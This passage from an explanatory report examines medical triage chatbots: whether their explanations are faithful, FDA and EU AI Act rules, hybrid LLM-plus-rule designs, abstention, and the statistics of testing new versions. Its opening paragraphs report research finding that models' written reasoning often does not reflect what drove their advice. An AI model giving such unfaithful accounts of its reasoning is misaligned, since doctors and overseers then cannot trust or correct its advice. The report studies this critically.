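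That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models usually had no reason to change it. The main scoring method also counted reasoning as unresponsive if it did not mention the new word, although sound reasoning can leave out a patient's sex when it makes no difference. In a separate test that avoids both problems, the researchers deleted steps from the written reasoning or replaced decisive words, then had the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the answers did not depend much on the reasoning. However, all 11 models were small, and the share of edits that had no effect ranged from 26% to 96% across them, so the result may not apply to the largest current models.

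*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, so a good record of correct advice is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. This may be because a model that has seen a case many times reaches the answer without needing the steps it writes down.

A stated reason can still expose an error. When ChatGPT Health justified waiting by saying that the asthma patient could speak in full sentences, a doctor could see that this was a poor reason, whether or not the advice was based on it. A good reason gives much less reassurance that the advice is right, because the model might have given an equally good reason for bad advice.

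### Do explanations make users safer?

Explanations make users safer if they help people tell good advice from bad. If they only make all advice more convincing, they also increase the harm from wrong advice. For example, if a chatbot under-triages 20 of its 1,000 users, and a persuasive explanation raises the share who follow its advice from 70% to 85%, three more of those 20 will stay at home.

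Most research has measured trust, which doesn't distinguish between these two effects. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, showed 750 people a video of a simulated chatbot consultation. It ended in a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Some viewers got no explanation, while others learned, for example, which answers had influenced the diagnosis or what would have changed it. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine, and at most a marginal one for temporal arteritis, which fewer people know about. The experiment did not test whether any explanation would help users catch mistakes.

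People may follow a symptom checker even without an explanation. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 494 Americans with no medical training judged how urgent a fictional case was. A mock symptom checker then contradicted whatever answer they had given, and they judged the case again. Of the 494, 384 (78%) switched to the app's advice, including 19 of the 34 who had been completely certain. Presenting the app as human-like or as AI made no measurable difference. The participants had nothing at stake, and someone with real symptoms might be less willing to switch. Still, the results suggest that an unexplained recommendation could persuade a woman who rightly suspected a heart problem to dismiss it.

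Users may also be poor judges of which explanations to believe. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 real questions from an online medical forum. The doctors saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the doctors rated them more accurate and complete. The group was small and most of the laypeople were in their twenties, so these results are only weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

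None of these experiments shows that explanations protect users from wrong advice. Telling the woman with the aching jaw which changes in her symptoms mean she should go to hospital might help her more than giving her a reason for staying at home. Such a warning would not need to accurately describe the model's internal workings.

### Readable models or tested ones

If attributions and written reasons are this unreliable, developers could restrict triage to models that people can read directly, such as rules, Bayesian networks and linear models. The best argument for this is the pneumonia project, where a readable rule exposed the asthma error, which would have improved the model's score on held-back records. Readable models also need not be much less accurate. In the Curai experiment with Stanford's records, simple linear models did as well as neural networks.

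One argument against favoring readable models is that a readable explanation doesn't help a patient who is wrongly sent home with a heart attack. Babylon's network was readable, but it still made the errors that Watkins found. Doctors also prescribe drugs that have done well in trials before anyone knows how they work. On this view, a developer should choose whichever model misses the fewest emergencies in good tests, and sometimes the readable one performs much worse, as SmartTriage's logistic regression did.

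Much of this disagreement depends on how many errors testing can find. Developers can collect enough cases of common complaints to judge a model by its test results, but they mostly can't do this for aortic dissection. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than one dissection in 20, they would need to test it on 59 cases with no misses. The average Kaiser hospital in the study described earlier diagnosed fewer than five a year, so collecting 59 there would take about 13 years. A doctor can check a written rule for dissection in minutes, but will catch only the mistakes that he or she recognises. The argument for readable knowledge is therefore strongest for rare emergencies and much weaker for common complaints such as sore throats.

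### Repairing the fault

In a rule-based checker, a doctor could add a rule that sends anyone over 50 with jaw ache and nausea to hospital. Staff could then run stored sessions through the new version and list every user whose advice changes, all of whom would be over 50 with both symptoms. In Babylon's 2016 graph, such an addition could only make a user's advice more urgent.

Other edits to the same graph have wider effects. If the doctor instead gave jaw ache two points towards the score for clinical worry, people with toothache might cross thresholds set for other complaints. A set of 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs that might interact, and no team will check them all by hand.

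Changing a probability to correct an error for one patient can cause the same error for others. In the woman's table, the ratio of 0.3 for "no chest pain" reflects an estimate that 70% of people having a heart attack have chest pain, while hardly anyone else does. Lowering the estimate to 55% raises the ratio to 0.45, so the chatbot would send her to hospital, along with other people without chest pain whose estimated risk was between about 0.7% and 1%. But the change also makes chest pain weaker evidence of a heart attack, by about a fifth. The chatbot would now tell people with chest pain whose estimated risk was between 1% and 1.3% to stay at home. The doctor can work this out on paper before releasing the change, and could write a red-flag rule to prevent it.

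Developers have to retrain a neural network instead, usually after adding the woman's case to its data with the correct label. Retraining changes other patients' scores, even in a linear model. One training step on her case adds the same amount to the weight of each symptom she reported. If that amount is 0.1, the score rises by 0.2 for a user with jaw ache and nausea, and by 0.1 for a user with nausea alone. In a neural network, cases share internal features that nobody has named, so developers cannot tell from the answers alone whose advice will change and have to test for new errors.

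A single case among 100,000 also has little influence, and repeating it or giving it more weight increases the side effects on other patients.

An LLM is the quickest to change, but the effects of a change are the hardest to predict. The chatbot's owner can add an instruction to treat jaw ache with nausea as a possible heart attack, but the model may not follow it every time, and the instruction may affect other advice. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead the engineer about the cause of an error. If the model's explanation was that a heart attack was unlikely without chest pain, but something else drove the advice, an instruction against that reasoning won't change the advice. The engineer can check by deleting "no chest pain" from the woman's message and comparing, say, 50 answers to each version.

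Fifty runs are necessary because one replay is weak evidence. In the urology test, Claude sometimes gave safe advice and sometimes unsafe advice on the same case, so an investigator who enters the woman's symptoms a month later may get the right answer. To establish what happened, the investigator needs the saved conversation and the exact version of the model.

### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reissued its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Under a 2016 law, such software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results,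 along with a warning when a patient's information is missing or unexpected. One example that fails to meet the criteria is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests next steps after a mammogram, partly because its users cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation.

This exemption does not cover chatbots for the public. It also requires that the recommendations go to health professionals, and under the guidance, software that advises patients or caregivers is a device. A tool for triage nurses might not qualify either, because the FDA considers that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent decision. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

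In practice, though, the FDA keeps a separate list of software for which it does not currently intend to enforce device requirements, because the risk to the public is lower. The list includes questionnaires about signs and symptoms that recommend a type of health care facility. An ordinary symptom checker generally fits this description, so it can fail to qualify for the exemption for reviewable advice and still face no enforced federal device rule requiring it to explain its recommendations.

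An LLM that chats freely is harder to place on that list. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set or propose policy. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper considers evaluating such devices somewhat as doctors are trained and licensed, with competence tests before release and repeated checks afterwards. This approach would give more weight to how well a device performs than to the reasons for its answers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

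The European Union's AI Act requires more, but most of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect. Its general transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, require chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Makers of text-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a further rule on marking AI-generated content, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Neither rule requires a chatbot to give reasons for its advice.

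The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems and include technical documentation, logging, human oversight and information for the organisations that use them. Logs would help an investigator most. A system can count as high-risk in two ways, with different dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | What this covers in triage | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| It is on the Act's own list of sensitive uses | Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
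| It is a medical device that an outside body must assess | Most medical devices that use AI | 2 August 2028 |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed both dates. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that some devices that are certified by their own makers may fall outside the device route. A pending revision of the EU's device rules could also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Under the list of sensitive uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines count a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, and the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot for mental health crises could qualify too. It is less clear whether a general symptom checker used at home would qualify.

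Article 86 of the Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The right covers systems on the list of sensitive uses, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that is high-risk only as a medical device. It also applies only if the organisation made a decision. When a chatbot tells a woman with an aching jaw to see her GP within a week, its owner can argue that she herself decided to stay at home.

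## Combining a learned model with fixed safety rules

A hybrid system combines learned parts with hand-written knowledge, in the hope that one will catch the other's mistakes. In the talk *From Symptom Checkers to Smart Chatbots*, Ribeiro, technology chief of the British company Healthily, describes a 68-year-old man who stumbled over his words, seemed confused, and then recovered. He and his daughter thought the cause was stress and waited until morning. It was a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come shortly before a full stroke.

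Suppose the daughter had typed into a chatbot, "Dad was talking funny for ten minutes but he's ok now." The chatbot should advise emergency care, but whether it does depends on how the developers combined the learned model with the fixed safety rules.

### An LLM asks the questions and a curated network decides

Here an LLM turns the daughter's message into terms that a hand-built Bayesian network can use, such as "slurred speech, now ended". The network updates its probabilities and picks the next question, which the LLM puts into everyday words. The network's final result sets the urgency level.

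The LLM might record confusion instead of slurred speech, or leave the episode out because it is over. The network's numbers might be wrong, as in any hand-built engine. The LLM might also soften "call an ambulance" when it words the result. Developers can prevent this by showing fixed text instead.

Healthily's symptom checker follows the same design, but uses smaller language models to read the message. It asks the user to confirm the symptom it has recognised, then checks for red flags before using the network. Confirmation works well for catching a symptom the software has wrongly added, but users may not notice one it has missed. Questioning lasts at least 12 rounds and stops once the network gives a condition a 90% probability. If that condition is harmless, dangerous ones may still account for up to 10% of the probability, so the red-flag questions have to come first.

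Missing findings are another weak point. If nobody has asked whether the man's arm went weak, the program must not treat the answer as no. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured the effects of this mistake using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard risk scores. An LLM marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the lowest and highest possible scores, and asked a question only if the answer could change the risk category. For example, a chest pain score of 0 to 3 means low risk. If a patient has 2 points and an unknown blood test could add up to 2 more, the final score could be above 3, so the code asks for the result. If the patient has no points so far, the score can't exceed 2, so the code doesn't ask.

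This version under-triaged 0.1% of patients. The same program under-triaged 8.5% when it treated unknown findings as normal. Nothing else differed, so the increase came from how the program handled unknown findings. Claude Opus 5.5 also under-triaged 0.1% when it handled the whole task by itself, so these results do not show that code must make the decision. The LLM did slightly worse than the code when the simulated clinician who answered the questions was sometimes wrong or unsure. The scores rely on hospital tests, so the percentages do not apply to people at home, but a chatbot can also make the mistake of treating a finding as normal when it has skipped the question.

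### Infermedica's 120 vignettes

The best-known product of this type is Conversational Triage from the Polish company Infermedica, which combines an LLM with the network behind its older questionnaire, Symptomate. Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage* reports that the new product performed "on par" with Symptomate in a test on 120 vignettes. GPT-4o's over-triage rate was 10 percentage points higher, and it asked an average of 7.1 questions, compared with 18.0.

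The comparison with Symptomate comes close to isolating the effect of the LLM interview, because both products use the same medical knowledge. The comparison with GPT-4o cannot separate the effects of the model, the questions and the medical knowledge, because the two systems differ in all three. Infermedica also published no under-triage rates with these results. A tool that over-triages more may miss fewer emergencies, so GPT-4o could have been the safer system by the definition used earlier.

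No independent test of the LLM version appears to have been published. Infermedica's *Research Studies* lists an Australian study in which Symptomate ranked the right condition first in 61% of cases, but that study tested the older tool and measured diagnosis. According to Infermedica's *Regulatory Compliance*, the company's European certificate covers the modules called Triage, Intake, Call Center Triage and Follow-up, but not Conversational Triage.

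### A test that changed one part at a time

The clearest evidence on this design comes from Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from Indian families, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of flagging emergencies for the nurses, using the same LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same 427 messages each time. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

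| Version | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| LLM decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| LLM decides, using the clinicians' detailed rules | 123 | 87 |
| LLM extracts the symptoms, code applies the rules | 119 | 73 |

The LLM caught 40 more emergencies when it was given better rules. Moving those rules out of the LLM and into code made no clear difference to accuracy, since a gap of four emergencies could easily be chance. The benefit therefore came from the content of the clinicians' rules, which the LLM could apply about as well as the code could. Noora Health's own clinicians set the reference answers by following the organisation's protocol, so the comparison favours any version that contains the protocol's rules.

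Separating the LLM from the rules made it possible to trace mistakes to one or the other. One pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure was 167. The LLM correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the system missed the emergency because the rule applied only to women already enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can fix that rule. In another message, a woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the LLM recorded that she herself had trouble breathing, an extraction error that engineers have to fix.

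Noora Health has used the version with separate rules since June 2026. It has flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary and reported no increase in missed emergencies, though they could report only the misses they noticed. Clinicians have added 48 rules without running a full evaluation each time. Adding a rule that flags an emergency cannot make the system miss another one, but narrowing an existing rule can, so that kind of edit needs a test. Jagga and colleagues suggest narrowing a rule about bleeding after childbirth that raised a false alarm.

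### Rules that can raise the urgency but never lower it

A developer can also let a learned model choose the urgency level and add red-flag rules on top:

final urgency = the more urgent of (the model's level, the rules' level).

Babylon's 2016 rule graph combined its outcomes in much the same way. In the TIA case, a model might suggest seeing a GP within a week, because most people who feel well again have nothing seriously wrong. A rule that treats new slurred speech as an emergency would raise this advice to calling an ambulance. But the rule won't fire if the software has recorded the man's speech as normal because it is normal now.

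*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage system with a strict rule layer. Any term on a list triggers the most urgent label, whatever the model's output, and the database rejects any record in which the layer has lowered the urgency. The paper acknowledges that the list is still empty because no clinician has approved any terms, so the layer currently changes nothing. A buyer could therefore confirm that the system has a rule layer that can never lower the urgency without learning that the layer has no effect.

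Even a full set of rules leaves gaps. Suppose the model catches 90% of emergencies, the rules cover 60% of them, and the software records the symptoms a rule needs 95% of the time. The rules then catch 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of emergencies. If the two layers fail independently, the share that both miss is

0.10 × (1 − 0.57) = 4.3%.

That is less than half the model's own miss rate, but the layers are unlikely to fail independently because they use the same answers. If the model also misses every emergency for which the software fails to record the needed symptoms, those cases account for 50 of its 100 misses per 1,000 emergencies, and the rules can't catch any of them. The rules catch 60% of the other 50, so 70 emergencies are still missed.

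The rules may also mainly cover typical cases, which the model already handles well. If they cover only 20% of the emergencies that the model misses despite having the right symptoms, 90 missed emergencies remain.

| Assumption | Model misses | Rules catch | Still missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| A misread symptom defeats both | 100 | 30 | 70 |
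| The rules also cover mostly easy cases | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The model's 90% and the rules' 57% are the same in every row, so a developer who tests the layers separately cannot tell which row applies. To find out, the developer has to count how many of the model's actual misses the rules catch.

In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) report results for a chatbot that answers Indian women's questions about pregnancy. Before its LLM answers, hand-written triggers and a program that matches symptom descriptions check for danger. A second check looks for signs of risk in the LLM's answer. On 450 test messages, made from 150 patient profiles in three languages, the system escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed same-day or emergency care and 24 of the 180 that did not.

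The second check made 160 of these 263 escalations. The layer in front of the LLM therefore caught at most 103 of the 270 cases and would have missed most of them on its own. The system also under-triaged about 13% of the roughly 135 immediate emergencies. It failed to escalate four and escalated another 14 only to same-day care. Jha and colleagues did not repeat the test with either layer switched off, so we don't know how many emergencies each would have caught by itself.

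### What each added rule costs

Since these rules can only raise the urgency, adding one more may seem harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 200 have an emergency, and each rule fires needlessly for 0.5% of the other 9,800. If the rules fire independently, the needless alarms add up:

| Number of rules | Users needlessly sent to hospital |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 479 |
| 50 | 2,173 |

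Real rules overlap, so the total would grow more slowly. But each new rule usually adds less benefit than the last, because doctors write the most important ones first.

Noora Health's detailed rules caught 40 more emergencies but caused 43 more false alarms in a test where about a third of the messages were emergencies. The trade-off would be worse if emergencies were rarer. With the same rates and 200 emergencies among 10,000 users, the rules would catch about 54 more emergencies and cause about 1,500 more false alarms, or 28 for each additional emergency caught.

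Developers can also reduce under-triage without rules by making the model more cautious, but this too increases over-triage. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 418,100 American emergency department visits, varying the penalty for under-triage. With equal penalties for under-triage and over-triage, the model under-triaged 13.0% of patients and over-triaged 12.6%. When under-triage was penalised three times as heavily, the rates were 9.6% and 15.1%, and at five times they were 8.0% and 18.5%. A fair test of a rule layer would therefore compare the model with rules to a version without rules that is cautious enough to cause as many needless visits. Comparing it with the unchanged model would credit the rules with catching emergencies that a more cautious model would also have caught.

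If false alarms make people stop believing the advice, fewer people with emergencies may go to hospital. Suppose the chatbot tells 190 of 200 people with emergencies to go, and 90% of them do, which makes 171. New rules raise the 190 to 194, but also cause so many false alarms that the share who go falls to 85%. About 165 people then go, six fewer than before.

How often this happens with triage chatbots is unknown. In the American study, many people classed as emergencies made no emergency visit, but nobody recorded whether earlier false alarms were the reason. Only people who deal with a chatbot repeatedly, such as regular users and nurses who receive its alarms all day, have a chance to learn to distrust it. Noora Health replaced its earlier system partly because it produced so many false alarms.

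### A learned classifier that feeds a Bayesian network

Some signs are hard to ask about but easy to see or hear. A classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, could analyze a photograph or recording and pass its result to a Bayesian network as one more piece of evidence.

In *Towards a Hybrid AI Solution for Emergency Department Patient Triage*, Sowerby, Ashaolu and colleagues plan to add formally verified classifiers to DAISY, a rule-based triage system that an English hospital is trying out. Patients answer questions on a touchscreen and measure their own vital signs, and more than 200 doctor-written rules produce a report for the medical team. A formally verified classifier is one with a mathematical proof that it has a stated property, for example that a slightly darker photograph never changes its result, but the proof doesn't show that the classifier is right about patients.

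In the TIA case, the advice could be wrong even if the classifier is right. Suppose the network puts the man's chance of a stroke or TIA at 3%, and a classifier then analyses a recording of his speech. During a stroke, 30% of patients sound normal, compared with 95% of people without one. A normal recording therefore multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and lowers the chance to just under 1%. That is below the 1% threshold from the heart attack example, so the chatbot advises him to stay at home. But he has recovered, so his speech would sound normal whether or not he had a TIA, and the recording should have barely changed the estimate. The error is in how the network uses the classifier's result, so testing the classifier alone would not find it.

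The hybrid DAISY is still mostly a plan. Its first classifier is meant to recognise yellowing in the whites of the eyes, a sign of liver disease and other conditions, but Sowerby and colleagues were still collecting the images to train it. They had drawn the full network, with 304 nodes and over 1,500 links, but had trained only a small part of it, for meningitis with signs of inflammation throughout the body. They trained that part on 700 simulated patients and tested it on 300 more.

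That example does show why someone might prefer a network to the existing rule, which requires that the patient is bothered by bright light and has had no recent injury. In the simulated data, 12% of the meningitis patients were not bothered by light and 15% had a recent injury, so the rule would miss at least a quarter of them. The network can still flag these patients if their other signs are strong enough. For a patient who gave the required answers and had a high temperature and a fast pulse, it estimated a 76.9% chance of meningitis, or 93.5% if the patient was also breathing fast. However, the same script generated the training and test patients, and the researchers did not run the old rule on them. The results show that the network learned the script, but they are little evidence of whether the hybrid would be safer in a hospital.

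### Models that abstain when unsure

Abstention means declining to judge a case and passing it to a person or to a cautious default. The developer sets a threshold, and the model decides only those cases where its confidence reaches it. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions ÷ cases the model decides.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the risk. In the TIA case, a model might be 55% confident that the man can stay at home. With a threshold of 80%, it passes him to a nurse, who asks what "talking funny" meant. If the model is 92% confident, it tells him to stay at home without a nurse seeing the message.

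Qiang and colleagues measured the effect with the more cautious model that under-triaged 9.6% of patients when it decided every case. When it passed on the 20% it was least sure of, it under-triaged 4.7% of the rest. For 1,000 patients, this means:

| | Decides every case | Passes on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model | 1,000 | 800 |
| Under-triaged by the model | 96 | 38 |
| Passed to a person | 0 | 200 |

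The other 58 patients the model would have under-triaged are among the 200 passed on to a person, and they are safe only if that person does better than the model. If the person under-triages 10% of the 200, or 20 patients, the total number under-triaged falls from 96 to 58. The study could not test whether a person would do better, because its reference answers were the urgency levels recorded in the emergency department, which themselves contain errors. The model also had access to vital signs.

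Accuracy figures for a system that can abstain mean little without the share of cases it answers. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Medical Triage* (Marchiori, Dykeman and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that IBM and the Swiss telemedicine company Medgate built from more than 900,000 case records. At a confidence threshold of 0.6, one version reached an F-score of 87.5% for high-risk cases. The F-score combines the share of high-risk cases a model finds with the share of its high-risk calls that are right. The paper does not report how many cases fell below the threshold.

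*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) tested a method designed to include the true outcome in its answer about 90% of the time. The method came close to this target, but in 72.7% of cases its answer included both possible outcomes, which doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

Abstention also depends on calibration. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers for older women but is right only 70% of the time, their cases pass the threshold and no one checks them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that such uneven calibration can make abstention harmful for under-represented conditions even when average calibration looks good. Higher confidence may not even mean that an answer is more likely to be correct. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025),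 abstaining based on one common confidence measure discarded about as many correct answers as wrong ones. The psychiatric test showed that an LLM's stated confidence would also be a poor basis for abstention. Detectors for unknown diseases or unfamiliar users can identify some further cases to pass on, with the limits already described.

Nurses must be available to take the cases the chatbot passes on. If it has 5,000 users a day and passes on 20% of them, and each case takes a nurse ten minutes, the service needs about 21 nurses working eight-hour shifts. If the man's daughter writes at 2 a.m. and the nurses start at eight, passing on his case means a six-hour wait, which for a TIA is under-triage. Defaulting to emergency care avoids the wait, but if no nurse is available, all 1,000 cases a day then count towards over-triage.

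### The August 2026 validation of Verily's assistant

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested the Personal Health Assistant, an app from the American company Verily. The tested version was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It asks the questions, screens for emergencies and chooses between immediate care, non-urgent care and self-care. Verily describes no curated network or fixed layer of rules, so the results are better evidence about an LLM working largely alone than about a hybrid system.

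The company generated 772 usable cases from a book of telephone protocols for nurses, and a program simulated the patients. Independent doctors, usually five per case, set the reference answers.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% range) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | Below 5% |
| Non-urgent case told to use self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | Below 15% |
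| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | Below 30% |

The assistant met a target only if the whole range fell below it, which happened only for over-triage. Its over-triage rate was far below the limit, so it had room to be more cautious. Its error rates could be higher in real use, because each simulated patient came with a detailed medical history that many users would not have.

The assistant under-triaged only 3 of the 312 cases that all five doctors considered urgent. It under-triaged 25 (27%) of the other 94 urgent cases, on which the doctors disagreed. Abstention could therefore help a great deal if the assistant could recognise cases on which doctors disagree, but the study did not test whether it can.

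It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show what a rule layer or a curated network would have changed. Verily could test the effect of a rule layer by adding red-flag rules that only raise the urgency and rerunning the same 772 conversations. The rules would have to come from a source other than the book of protocols on which the cases were based, or the test would overstate their benefit.

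## Testing a learned version before and after release

To find out whether a learned version is safer than the hand-built one it would replace, developers can run both on the same cases and look at every case where the advice changed. Here is an invented test on 400 emergencies:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 370 | 12 |
| Old version misses | 14 | 4 |

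The old version catches 382 emergencies (95.5%) and the new one 384 (96.0%). The new version also makes 12 new errors, meaning cases that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. The old version would have sent these 12 patients to hospital, but the new one gives them advice that is not urgent enough. If a developer published only the two percentages, readers would see a small improvement but not the new errors.

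Nobody could work out from the averages that there were 12 new errors. The same two percentages would fit any number from 0, if the new version missed only patients whom the old one also missed, to 16, if the two versions never missed the same patient.

The test doesn't establish that the new version is better, either. Only the 26 cases on which the versions differ are relevant to that question, and a split of 14 to 12 could have arisen by chance. The new version could plausibly be anywhere from two percentage points worse to three points better.

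When one LLM replaces another, chance also affects the count of new errors. Suppose a model catches each of 24 borderline emergencies half the time. A second run of the same model would then miss about six that the first run caught, and catch about six that the first run missed. Developers therefore need to run each case several times, and to compare the old model with itself before they compare it with the new one.

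### Who bears the new errors

One argument for switching is that keeping the old version would catch 12 patients whom the new one would miss, but leave at home 14 whom the new one would catch. Anyone who gives the 12 special weight because the old version would have helped them has to explain why the 14 count for less. If the percentages are right and the errors fall at random, switching lowers every user's chance of being missed in an emergency from 4.5% to 4.0%, so each user, before falling ill, would have reason to choose the new version.

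The argument is much weaker if the new errors fall mainly on a group that the developer could have named in advance. Suppose the 400 emergencies divide like this:

| Age | Emergencies | New errors | Errors repaired | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 100 | 9 | 3 | −6 points |
| 75 or under | 300 | 3 | 11 | +2.7 points |

The totals are unchanged, but the old version would probably be safer for a woman of 80. The developer could keep the old version for users over 75, which would avoid most of the new errors.

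The counts also don't reflect how serious each emergency was. If most of the 14 had kidney infections and several of the 12 had aortic dissections, the new version could miss fewer emergencies and still cause more deaths. Nurses' experience with the old version matters too. After years of working with it, they may know which callers it tends to underrate and ask them an extra question, but they haven't learned to do this for the new version's mistakes.

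With a split of 14 to 12, I would not expect safety alone to decide between the versions. The new version might still be worth having if it sent far fewer people to hospital needlessly, which developers can check with a second table for the patients without an emergency. Developers can also run both versions and give the more urgent of the two answers. That would catch 396 of the 400 emergencies but produce both versions' false alarms. Alternatively, clinicians can read the 12 cases and write red-flag rules for them. They would then have to test the result on fresh cases, because rules written for those 12 patients will catch them whether or not they help anyone else.

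### How many emergencies a test needs

If a version misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it makes no mistakes in a test of n emergencies is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 300, this falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Zero misses in 300 emergencies therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for the limit is 3/n. If one session in 200 is such an emergency, the numbers grow quickly:

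| Miss rate to rule out | Emergencies needed, with no misses | Ordinary sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600,000 |

A session counts only if someone later finds out what was wrong with the user. A single miss among the 300 emergencies raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. Good versions will often fail the test, since one that misses only 0.5% of emergencies has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 300.

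Showing that one version is better than another takes far more cases. If the true rates were those in the first example, a paired test would need about 20,000 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point difference. At one emergency in 200 sessions, the test would need about four million sessions, slightly more than Rwanda's national service handled in four years.

Developers can save time by starting from known emergencies, for example by asking patients admitted with heart attacks what they felt beforehand. But those patients already know what was wrong, which may change how they describe their symptoms, and this method misses anyone who died at home. The 300 also have to be different patients.

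### Tests that put no user at risk

Testing starts with fixed vignettes because a developer can run thousands overnight and list every case where the advice has changed. The vignettes become less useful as the team fixes the failures found with them, because the score then rises faster than the system improves. An outside group can keep a second set that the developers never see.

Cases in which someone came to harm, like those in the Swedish test on past adverse events, are harder, but they are easy to misuse in a comparison. If a company collects 50 cases that its old version got wrong, the old version scores zero on them. A new version that gets 30 right looks much better, but it may also make errors that the old version didn't, and these can't show up in a set that contains only the old version's failures. The comparison needs just as many difficult cases that the old version handled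 well.

In silent running, the old version keeps advising users while the new one processes the same answers but only logs its advice. At the rates in the first example, 100,000 sessions would include about 500 emergencies. The old version would catch 15 that the new one missed, the new one would catch about 17 that the old one missed, and both would miss five. Clinicians can find the first two groups by reviewing the sessions in which the versions disagree.

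The five that both versions miss are much harder to find. If both versions advise home or routine care in 80,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 of these has about a 6% chance of including any of the five.

Silent running also cannot test the new version's questions. If the new version includes a question about breathlessness that the old one did not, the log contains no answer to it. This matters most for an LLM that conducts its own interview, because the interview is much of what has changed.

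Testing this way also raises an ethical problem, because the new version will sometimes recommend an ambulance while the user is reading advice to stay at home. The service has to decide beforehand whether a nurse will phone these users immediately. Most of these warnings may be false alarms, but I find it hard to defend a study in which nobody reads them until a month later.

### Google's supervised study in a Boston clinic

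The next stage is to let patients use the new system while a clinician watches. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did this with AMIE, which Google built on its Gemini 2.5 language models. Between April and November 2025, adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript.

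A doctor watched every conversation live on a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by the AI or asked to end it, or if the conversation could cause clinical harm. Afterwards, the doctor corrected any mistakes with the patient. A hundred patients completed the chat, and the main analysis included the 98 who went on to their appointment.

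The supervising doctors stopped none of the conversations. The final diagnosis, as judged from the patient's records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of up to seven in 88 of the 98 cases, among the first three in 73, and at the top in 55. Other doctors, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference in safety between its management plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's transcript, so the two sets of plans were not independent.

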